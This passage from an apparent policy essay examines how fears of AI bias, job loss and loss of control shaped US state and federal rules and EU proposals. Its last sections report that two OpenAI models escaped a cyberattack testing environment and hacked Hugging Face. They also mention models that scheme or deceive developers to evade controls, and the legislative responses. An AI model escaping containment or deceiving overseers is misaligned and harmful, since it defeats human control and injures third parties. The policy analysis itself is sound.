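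This argument threatens any law that pushes companies to equalise results, but it is much weaker against one that only makes them explain a decision. The new Act leaves out the diversity exemption, as Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes. The lawsuit need not have been the reason, because the exemption was part of the definition of algorithmic discrimination, which was also removed. Negotiators had also been working on the replacement for about six months by the time it passed, so they started long before xAI sued, though the suit probably added urgency.

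Labour and consumer advocates lost most of what they asked for. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, complained that the new law dropped the analyses of discrimination. The federation also failed to get the 60-day grace period removed. Representative Javier Mabrey voted for the bill but said it did "nowhere near enough" and wanted people to be able to sue under it, according to KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). None of the witnesses listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) opposed the bill outright at its Senate hearing. Unions, consumer groups and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce asked for amendments.

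Colorado is an unusually good test of whether fear determines which rules a legislature chooses, because its legislature responded to the same fear twice. The first law required an assessment and notices, while the second required only notices. Senator Robert Rodriguez was a main sponsor of both, and legislators were still voicing concern in 2026 about software that decides who gets a job or a home. National polls suggest that worry about AI had grown between the two laws. Fear of bias therefore can't explain why the legislature dropped the assessment, but two years of organised opposition can.

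Even the weaker law may have little effect for some time. It starts on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the detailed rules for October 26, 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. But an April 2026 court order, which both sides agreed to, bars him from investigating any violation that occurs before the 14th day after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also covers the replacement law, and xAI doesn't have to make its request until 28 days after the rules are final. The docket showed no such request by mid-November. The legislature set aside $46,190 for enforcement and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). That money covers a budget year in which the law applies for only six months, but it is still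 very little for a law that reaches most large employers, lenders and insurers in the state.

The 2024 Act has remained a political target since its repeal. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a Trump administration proposal against state AI laws singled it out in July 2026.

### Illinois and the older discrimination laws

Illinois took a simpler route and amended its civil rights statute. Since January 1, 2026, employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and they may not use it in a discriminatory way, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The amendment also forbids using postcodes as a stand-in for race or other protected characteristics, but it does not require an audit.

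The Illinois prohibition is better classed as a liability rule than as a ban, because employers may use any hiring tool until it discriminates, and they face consequences afterwards through complaints and lawsuits. Illinois law already prohibited discrimination in hiring, so the amendment mostly removes doubt about whether employers remain responsible when software makes the choice.

Federal discrimination law is also decades older than AI hiring tools, and one lawsuit under it could affect more software than any of the new state laws. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was turned down every time. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday denies that its software discriminates and argued that it does not make hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court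 in San Francisco let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent when its software screens people for them.

In May 2025 she provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The order did not decide whether the software discriminates. Workday had told the court that its customers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, so the group could be very large. Losing a case of that size would give a software maker a strong reason to test for bias even where no law requires an audit.

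Mobley could suspect the software because he had applied to many employers that used the same supplier. A woman rejected by the tutoring company iTutorGroup applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000. So applicants can sometimes detect bias without an audit, but they need persistence or luck, and a fixed age limit is much easier to expose than a subtle statistical pattern.

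New York, Colorado and Illinois all require notices, as the theory predicts. Of the three, only New York requires an audit, though the EU's AI Act has its own assessments for high-risk uses. Liability matters more than the theory predicts, and it has to work without the information that audits would supply. Even New York's audits would not have helped Mobley much, because they do not cover age.

Colorado's new law makes some lawsuits easier. When someone sues under existing state discrimination law, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, so a developer can be responsible if the deployer used the software as intended. The law also voids contracts that shift a company's share of the blame to the other party. A spokesperson for a labour and consumer alliance welcomed this as a path to holding developers accountable. It is probably the most useful thing the bill's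 critics got, although claimants still have to find their own evidence of bias.

### Why cities banned police face recognition

On May 14, 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to forbid city departments, including the police, to use face recognition. In the ordinance, the board gave two reasons for the ban: face recognition will worsen racial injustice, and it threatens people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. Other cities followed, including Oakland and Boston. Portland, Oregon, also forbade private businesses to use face recognition in places open to the public.

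The second reason, fear of surveillance, makes a ban much more logical. If bias were the only problem, a city could require its supplier to show that the software works equally well on every group, and lift the restriction once the supplier had done so. But for people who fear surveillance, a system that recognises everyone perfectly is the worst of all, so no audit could reassure them. In theory, a ban can follow when people reject a use on principle, as people who objected to surveillance could.

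The city's role as the buyer also matters. A council can tell its own police what not to buy without imposing costs on local employers or creating a new agency to inspect thousands of companies. San Francisco's police were not using face recognition at the time, so the ban took nothing away from them. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, were regulating private companies that could sue, lobby or threaten to move.

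Having a public buyer was not enough on its own to produce a ban, however. Courts are public bodies too, and the evidence of bias in COMPAS was more direct than the evidence in *Gender Shades*, but Wisconsin and Idaho chose disclosure. People can picture a camera that recognises them in the street more easily than a risk score in a court file. COMPAS also does not watch anyone. Judges who stop using COMPAS still have to predict who will reoffend, with biases of their own, while police who stop using face recognition go back to ordinary detective work. Each of these differences makes face recognition the likelier target for a ban, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

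In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. Despite this clear example of the harm, Detroit did not ban the technology. When the city settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on a match alone. The police already used the software and wanted to keep it, which suggests that a ban is easiest to pass before anyone depends on the technology.

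Bans have needed adjustment even where they lasted. San Francisco had to amend its ordinance within months because it had accidentally banned city staff from using phones that unlock by face recognition. Other places ended or loosened their restrictions. California's three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras lapsed at the start of 2023. New Orleans, which had banned police use in 2020, allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, after the police and the mayor pressed for it.

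In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. In 2022, the legislature allowed it for a list of purposes, provided the software had scored at least 98% accuracy in federal tests and performed about equally well across race, skin tone and sex. This condition resembles New York's hiring audit but goes further, because police cannot use software that fails the test. It addresses the fear of bias fairly directly, but the law does not address the fear of surveillance, because it gives police a more accurate surveillance tool.

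## What rules has fear of job loss produced?

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament responded to two fears about robots. Members worried that robots would injure people, so they asked for liability and insurance rules. They also worried that robots would take people's jobs, but for this they asked for little more than monitoring. American legislators have since responded to fear of job loss in much the same way, with laws that mostly require employers to report on automation. The transfers that theorists recommend are still proposals.

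### The robot tax that Europe dropped

Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, drafted the resolution in 2016. Basic Income News (2017) quotes her as writing that "a general basic income should be seriously considered" because of robots' possible effects on jobs. According to Digital Watch's *Draft report of the European Parliament proposes ‘civil law rules’ for robots*, she also raised the idea of requiring companies to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could base taxes and social security contributions on the figures.

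The clause on jobs that reached the full Parliament was milder. The European Parliament's *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* proposed "an inclusive debate" about new employment models and the future of tax and social systems, including a possible basic income. Reda (2017), a member of the Parliament, wrote on the eve of the vote that conservatives wanted to delete the whole clause because it mentioned basic income. The Parliament cut the call for a debate. In the text it adopted, the European Parliament (2017) asks the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to monitor job trends and study how automation might affect social security. Insurance Journal's *EU Lawmakers Call for Law Regulating Rise of Robots, Including Self-Driving Cars* (2017) reported this as the rejection of a robot tax, though the clause had proposed only a debate.

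Opponents objected mostly to the remedy. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Kalogeraki, 2017) summarised the debate. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, said that a robot tax would kill innovation and drive engineers elsewhere. Michał Boni, from the centre-right, thought it was the wrong time for new taxes and preferred programmes to help workers adjust. Only the Czech liberal Dita Charanzová dismissed the fear, saying that people should reject the belief that robots will take everyone's job. Delvaux did not reply directly to either point, but argued that nobody could predict the balance of jobs lost and created, and that people would need an income if work became scarce.

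The resolution passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to EU Reporter's *#Robots and #ArtificialIntelligence* (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The Parliament's own online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Excluding abstentions, about three-quarters of the votes were in favour on either count. Delvaux blamed a "right-wing coalition" of liberals, the centre-right and conservatives for the missing clause.

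The European Parliament dealt with both fears in the same vote, so differences in party strength or legal tradition can't explain why they led to different instruments. Fear of accidents led it to request liability rules, roughly as Shavell's theory predicts. Fear of job loss should have led to transfers, and Delvaux's draft pointed that way, but a majority refused to discuss the cost. The Parliament can only ask the Commission for laws, so its request did not guarantee liability rules. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, although a separate directive extended product liability to software in 2024.

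### Four reporting rules

American states already required employers to announce large layoffs in advance, so legislators who feared AI layoffs could add a question to an existing form. Three states have done this (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). New York's legislature has also passed a separate bill that would require yearly reports.

| Rule | What the employer must report | Status |
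|---|---|---|
| New York's layoff form (2025) | Whether the layoff is due to automation and, if so, which technology | In use; no filing cited AI in the first year |
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 (2026) | Whether the layoff is connected to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 (2026) | Whether a mass layoff results wholly or substantially from AI or other automation, and which job functions the technology will take over | Starts in July 2027 |
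| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of jobs and hours lost or gained because of AI, and of posts left unfilled | Passed in June 2026; no decision by the governor reported by early December |

Connecticut's act also requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring to job applicants, so it uses notices to address both job loss and bias. California's employment department will have to publish a quarterly summary of layoffs due to technology and study AI's effect on hiring. None of the four rules requires an employer to keep or retrain a worker, or to pay anyone more.

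### Why a form can stay empty

New York's empty form may mean that AI caused no large layoffs there. Estimates of how many layoffs AI causes vary widely. According to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), Gallup found that 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason, while the tracking firm SkillSyncer found AI or automation to be an explicit contributing cause of 56% of the layoffs it recorded. The consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts announced job cuts, attributes 21% of those in the first eleven months of 2026 to AI. "Main reason" is a stricter test than "contributing cause". Some of these layoffs also happened after the form's first year.

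Suppose New York received 100 layoff notices in that year. If AI was behind 1% of layoffs, there is about a 37% chance that none of the notices should have mentioned it, so it would be unsurprising if none did. If AI was behind 5%, the chance falls to about 0.6%. *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (Whittaker, 2026) gives a national share close to 5% for 2025. That figure counts jobs, not notices, so it is only a rough guide, but it suggests that some employers left AI out of their notices.

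They may have done so honestly. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". For example, an insurer's claims staff might each handle a fifth more cases with the help of AI. If sales then fall and the insurer lays off 60 people, the manager filling in the form can truthfully attribute the layoffs to falling sales, even though the insurer would have laid off fewer people without the software.

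Many lost jobs also never appear on a form. If the insurer stops replacing people who retire, it lays nobody off and files no notice. This may be more common than layoffs. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili said that the data on young workers in the most exposed fields looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026). She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out.

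Employers have little reason to tell a labour department that AI caused job cuts, since doing so could bring bad publicity and no benefit. But companies can evidently identify AI as a cause when they want to, as some have done for investors. Jack Dorsey told shareholders that AI was the reason for cutting his company Block from about 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000, and Oracle told the federal securities regulator that adopting AI had led to reductions in its workforce.

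A form that required more detail might help. A New York bill, S8928, would make employers estimate the percentage of positions affected and describe the technology, according to BillTrack50. The bill went to the Senate's labour committee in January 2026, and BillTrack50 lists no action since.

### New York's wider reporting bill

The AI Labor Information Act would extend reporting to jobs that disappear without a layoff. Its text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), covers businesses in the state that have more than 50 employees or are publicly traded. By March 1 each year, they would have to estimate how many people they displaced or hired "due in full or in part" to AI, how many had their hours changed, and how many posts they decided not to refill, such as those of the insurer's retiring staff. They would also have to describe what they use AI for and how people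 oversee it.

The bill calls these reports "impact assessments", but it doesn't require anyone to check the estimates, so the reporting requirement is a disclosure rule under the definitions used here. A business that fails to report could be fined up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year, but the state labour commissioner would waive or reduce the fine if the business corrected the failure within 90 days of a warning. A large company could easily afford the fine, and it could comply more cheaply by submitting low estimates.

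Opponents doubted that the numbers would be very informative. Senator George Borrello asked whether using ChatGPT to write an advertisement, instead of hiring somebody, would count. He thought the labour department could get the information it wanted from a survey. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wanted the state to concentrate on retraining. He pointed out that most AI tools make workers more productive and do not directly replace them, so companies would answer differently. This is a serious objection to a bill that would produce only data, though even inconsistent estimates might show that, say, banks are cutting far more jobs than hospitals.

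The bill passed the Senate by 38 to 22 and the Assembly by 105 to 35. The state AFL-CIO, the Communications Workers of America and the Teamsters then joined its sponsors in urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). She has until the end of 2026 to decide. In November she signed 40 bills from a batch of 61 and vetoed the other 21 (Clark, *Full list*, 2026), but no news of a decision on this one had appeared by early December.

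Disclosure rules are not always easy to pass. One of those vetoes blocked a bill that would have made generative AI systems warn users that their answers may be wrong, even though the legislature had approved it almost unanimously. Hochul objected that the bill would also cover artistic work and might violate free-speech protections (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it. Her objection would hardly apply to an employer's report to a labour department, but lobbying might also work against a reporting requirement. The law firm Thompson Coburn thought she might sign the reporting bill in exchange for an agreement to delay the first reports.

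### What Congress proposed first

Federal legislators also began by seeking information. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, by the research organisation GovAI, reviews the six bills introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026 that explicitly aimed to assess or address AI's effects on the labour market. It identifies two main priorities, better data and support for training. For example, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act would, among other things, add questions about AI to federal surveys.

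The severity of the feared job losses did not determine how strict the proposed rules were. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican sponsor of the Clarity Act, said that experts project AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, yet the bill would only require reporting. Hawley had also co-sponsored the 2023 proposal to license powerful AI, so he is not generally opposed to stronger regulation.

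Training comes closer to a transfer, but the money does not always reach people who have lost their jobs. The AI Workforce Training Act would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on training staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The credit is for training current employees, so it might prevent some layoffs but would not help people already laid off.

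GovAI doubts that employers can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, and that training schemes could grow fast enough if job losses came quickly. Its recommendations include strengthening unemployment insurance. The lack of new transfers is easy to overinterpret, because workers who lose their jobs to AI can already claim ordinary unemployment benefits. A legislature that did nothing would still be providing some of the transfers recommended in theory.

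### Taxes and benefits

In August 2026, Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs proposed much larger transfers when they introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. It would tax large AI companies either on their AI revenue or on the tokens they sell, which are the small units of text or other data that AI models process. According to Osmonbekov, the tax would be 3% of revenue or 2% of the tokens' value, whichever is more, while unemployment is 5% or less. At those rates, the token tax would apply only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times the revenue. The rates would rise with unemployment.

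The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as housing and child care, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). A company with $30 billion in AI revenue would pay at least $900 million, enough for 15,000 jobs at $60,000 each. Paying for jobs instead of benefits also fits the polls, in which people want to keep jobs as well as help those who lose them.

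Casar also presents the tax as a way to save existing jobs, by offsetting the tax advantage companies get from automating. At the starting rates, the effect would be small. If an employer saves $50,000 by replacing a $60,000 worker with a $10,000 AI service, a 3% tax reduces that saving by at most about $300. The tax is therefore much better suited to raising money than to slowing automation, unless unemployment pushes the rate far higher.

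In September, Senator Mark Kelly proposed the Make AI Work for Americans Act. It would make the companies that benefit most from AI pay into a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Dedicating the fund to these groups would make it harder for a later Congress to spend the money on something else.

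Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced in October, would build on existing unemployment insurance. Blake (2026) explains in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* that the bill would raise the maximum benefit period, now 26 weeks in most states, to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%. It would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the system, such as gig workers, and "transition wages" for people who retrain after technology displaces them. A separate proposal would tax data centres to help fund assistance for workers.

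These bills differ in whether anyone has to prove that AI took a particular job. Casar's tax rate and Wyden's longer benefits depend on the unemployment rate, which the government already measures. Transition wages depend on why a worker lost the job, so they would face the same difficulty as New York's form. That difficulty can be overcome. For decades, the federal Trade Adjustment Assistance programme investigated whether imports had caused a layoff before paying the workers, until its authorisation lapsed in 2022. But a trigger based on the unemployment rate can miss people too. The American labour force is about 170 million, so a million newly unemployed people would raise the rate by only 0.6 percentage points. AI could eliminate several occupations without bringing unemployment close to 8.5%.

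None of these transfers had become law by early December 2026. Blake thinks Wyden's bill is unlikely to get through a Senate committee that Republicans control, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. All the transfers' sponsors are Democrats, whereas Republicans have co-sponsored both the Clarity Act and the PREPARE Act. So members of both parties voice the fear of job loss, but they agree on little beyond finding out more about the problem. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reported in October that many recent proposals still centred on training.

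### Where workers have limited automation

A few rules stop employers from replacing people, and organised workers pushed for most of them. After a 148-day strike in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which AI cannot count as a writer and studios cannot make writers use it. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in 2024, and the six-year contract they ratified in 2025 keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment.

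These are private contracts, so a count of laws would not include them. Classified as a law would be, the dockworkers' clause is a ban, which in theory should play only a minor role in responses to job loss. The workers had an obvious reason to prefer a ban to compensation. Compensation would have depended on Congress, while the employers were already negotiating and losing money every day.

Unions have done less well when they asked legislators for similar protection. In 2023, the Teamsters backed a California bill to require a trained human in every heavy self-driving truck. Both chambers passed it by large majorities, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed a similar bill in 2024. The unions argued from safety as well as jobs, so fear of job loss only partly explains the bills.

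Old traffic rules can protect drivers' jobs without a new law. New York has long required a person at the wheel. In February 2026 Governor Hochul withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the legislature, where drivers' groups had opposed it. An organised group can keep an existing restriction much more easily than it can persuade a governor to sign a new one.

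Governments have also accepted limits on themselves as employers. A New York law from December 2024 protects state employees from losing their jobs or hours to AI, and a California law from the same year requires the instructor of a community college course to be a qualified person. Like San Francisco's ban on face recognition, these laws restrict the government's own agencies and not private companies. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes Governor Hochul as having long tried to balance the interests of unions and industry. A rule about the state's own staff lets a governor satisfy unions without upsetting many businesses.

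Unions won limits on automation mainly where they could stop work or where the government was the employer. Union support alone cannot explain the limits, because unions also sponsored or backed the reporting rules that lost their job protections, including California's. Only about 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Freelance translators and illustrators were among the first to lose work to AI, but they have no single employer to strike against and have won no comparable limits.

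### A first step or a substitute?

Sponsors of reporting rules usually present them as a beginning. Senator Michelle Hinchey, who wrote New York's reporting bill, calls it "a starting point". The sponsor of California's SB 951 called that law an "important first step", and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, said much the same about the data his PREPARE Act would collect. Their argument is reasonable, because a legislature that doesn't know which workers are losing their jobs can easily spend money on the wrong ones.

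Some sponsors of reporting bills have gone on to back a tax. Jacobs introduced the House version of the Clarity Act in June 2026, saying that Congress needed the data to "legislate accordingly", and joined Casar's tax bill two months later. Casar and Foushee had also proposed a government study of AI and jobs before they proposed the tax. None of them waited for the data, so their reporting bills may have been a political first step toward the tax without providing evidence for it.

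But in the states, the stronger measure often came first. Hinchey's original bill, from 2025, would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. She told National Law Review that she dropped the tax because people kept asking where the money would go and she had no good answer. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who worked with her on the revisions, thought removing the tax was essential because companies should not be penalised for becoming more productive. In California, SB 951 lost its job rights and back pay before it became law. Delvaux's proposals were also cut back, and almost ten years later the European Union still has no robot tax.

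In all three cases, legislators removed a stronger measure and left reporting or monitoring in place. This fits the view that reporting rules substitute for stronger measures better than the view that they are a first step toward them. It does not prove that reporting rules prevent transfers, because the stronger measures may have failed anyway. Hinchey's tax had not passed on its own, and Newsom might have vetoed a version of SB 951 that gave workers rights to other jobs.

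A better test will be whether states that collect the data adopt transfers more often than states that don't. California's rule starts in July 2027, and New York's yearly reports would start in March 2027 at the earliest, so this comparison won't be possible for some years. The quality of the data will affect whether states adopt transfers. With good figures, a legislature could see whom to help and roughly what it would cost, but if employers leave the form blank, opponents of a tax can cite an official record of no job losses from AI.

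## What rules has fear of losing control produced?

Fear of losing control of AI first led American politicians to propose licensing. In theory, licensing is also the right approach when a failure could do more damage than the developer could pay for. By late 2026, neither Congress nor any state had adopted it. California and New York had passed disclosure rules, Illinois had passed similar rules that also required an audit, and members of Congress were proposing powers to stop dangerous models.

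### The licences of 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would form "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He wanted the agency to test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and escaping onto the internet. He also wanted independent experts to audit developers.

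Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published their framework that September. An independent oversight body would license general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, as well as models for risky uses such as face recognition. To get a licence, developers would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents. The framework also proposed audits, disclosure requirements and a right to sue AI companies for harm. Its inclusion of face recognition shows that loss of control was only one of the fears behind it.

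The framework was an outline, not a bill. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power, but it lapsed. When Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, they replaced the licence with a test. The Department of Energy would examine models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would assess the likelihood of incidents such as loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a model hides its aims from the people overseeing it. A developer could not release a model without taking part, but the bill doesn't set a result the model must achieve.

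The same two senators therefore asked for less in 2025 than in 2023, although the later bill describes loss of control in more detail. OpenAI's position had changed more than theirs. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a wider shift among governments over these years from safety to investment and competition. None of these changes suggests that people had become less afraid of AI.

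### California's two bills

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Unlike a licensing system, it would have let developers judge that risk themselves, without an official's approval, but the state could have sued them if they got it wrong.

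Early versions of the bill would also have created a state office for frontier models. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop the office and to stop the state from penalising developers before harm occurred. The August amendments largely met both requests, though the attorney general could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. Google, Meta and OpenAI still opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

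Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give people "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology". That is a reason to cover more models, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, applies most of its duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which leaves out companies that SB 1047 would have covered. One draft required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but CSIS notes that the final text dropped this requirement. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. Unless he had changed his mind about small models, the burden on developers probably mattered more to him than the objection he stressed in 2024.

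New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way within a single bill. The legislature passed a strict version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after its sponsors agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE, final text (starts January 2027) |
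|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, with a lower tier for modified models | More than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | None | None |
| Dangerous releases | Ban if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | None | None; the June 2025 version had a similar ban |
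| Liability and penalties | After serious harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training (30% for later violations), plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional; developer must disclose whether it uses outside assessors | Same as SB 53 |
| Published safety framework | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
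| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | None |

A safety framework is a document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces the risk of catastrophe. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, California requires developers to cover matters such as cybersecurity and incident response in their frameworks and to review the frameworks every year. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and risks. The Institute for Law & AI explains that "transparency" in frontier AI bills usually means these two kinds of document.

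SB 53 requires a developer to publish a framework and follow it. But the developer writes the framework and decides how much risk to accept, so a company could comply by publishing a high tolerance for risk and keeping to it.

The penalties fell even further than the duties. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing to train a model and then broke the rules in a way that killed people, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue at which its main duties apply. In either case, victims could still sue under ordinary law.

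### Who removed the stricter clauses

Industry opposition explains most of the cuts. SB 1047's shutdown requirement was among its most controversial clauses, and CSIS found it in none of the newer state bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Wiener added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, but it was gone from the final text. New York's bill also lost this duty, which had met "fierce opposition", along with its protection for whistleblowers. Hochul had asked for a text much closer to California's. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline and gained an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but lost the ban on dangerous releases.

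CSIS concludes that the strictest proposals failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Several leading companies were already publishing safety frameworks when California's SB 53 required them to. This helps explain why Anthropic, which had asked for changes to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

Legislators named the fear more explicitly as the rules got weaker. All the American state bills that CSIS compared cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. SB 53 was the first to list loss of control as a separate risk, and New York added it in the same amendments that removed the ban on dangerous releases. The requirement to be able to shut a model down best fits this fear, yet it disappeared from these texts, which suggests that naming a fear does not lead legislators to the rule that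 best addresses it.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026, largely follows the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first audits are set for January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with its obligations, not whether its models are safe. The audit requirement had failed in two larger states, but it passed in Illinois despite industry opposition.

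### An escape and three remedies

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment, got onto the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Because this was a real loss of control with a victim, legislators' responses to it show unusually directly which regulatory tools they associate with the fear of losing control.

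Three members of Congress responded to the same event in different ways. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, called for a kill switch, saying that powerful systems could "go rogue" or resist human intervention (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued for transparency, saying in a press release from Representative Lori Trahan's office that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted new rules on containing models during development (Alexandra Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

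The dates also suggest that the first two proposals did not come from the escape. Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, but the bill's text has a drafting date of July 13. Houchin's transparency bill grew out of a discussion draft from early June. The escape probably helped both bills get attention, as Kingdon would expect, but the rules they propose had already been worked out. Only Subramanyam's containment language seems to have followed the escape.

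California's SB 53 might not have required OpenAI to report the escape. The law counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, so a hacked company doesn't qualify. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but not during tests designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI published an account anyway. The gap is awkward for supporters of disclosure laws, because a model's escape from its developer is what officials would most want to hear about.

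### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, lead the most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which divides developers into tiers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and tell the Department of Commerce about serious incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. The very largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years, must also have another evaluator assess whether their precautions are adequate.

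The FRONTIER Act's tiers depend on spending as well as revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft had used a $500 million revenue threshold. A company that spends $2 billion developing models and earns $100 million would avoid most of California's duties but would count as a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Counting spending suits the fear of losing control, since a model can escape before it generates any revenue.

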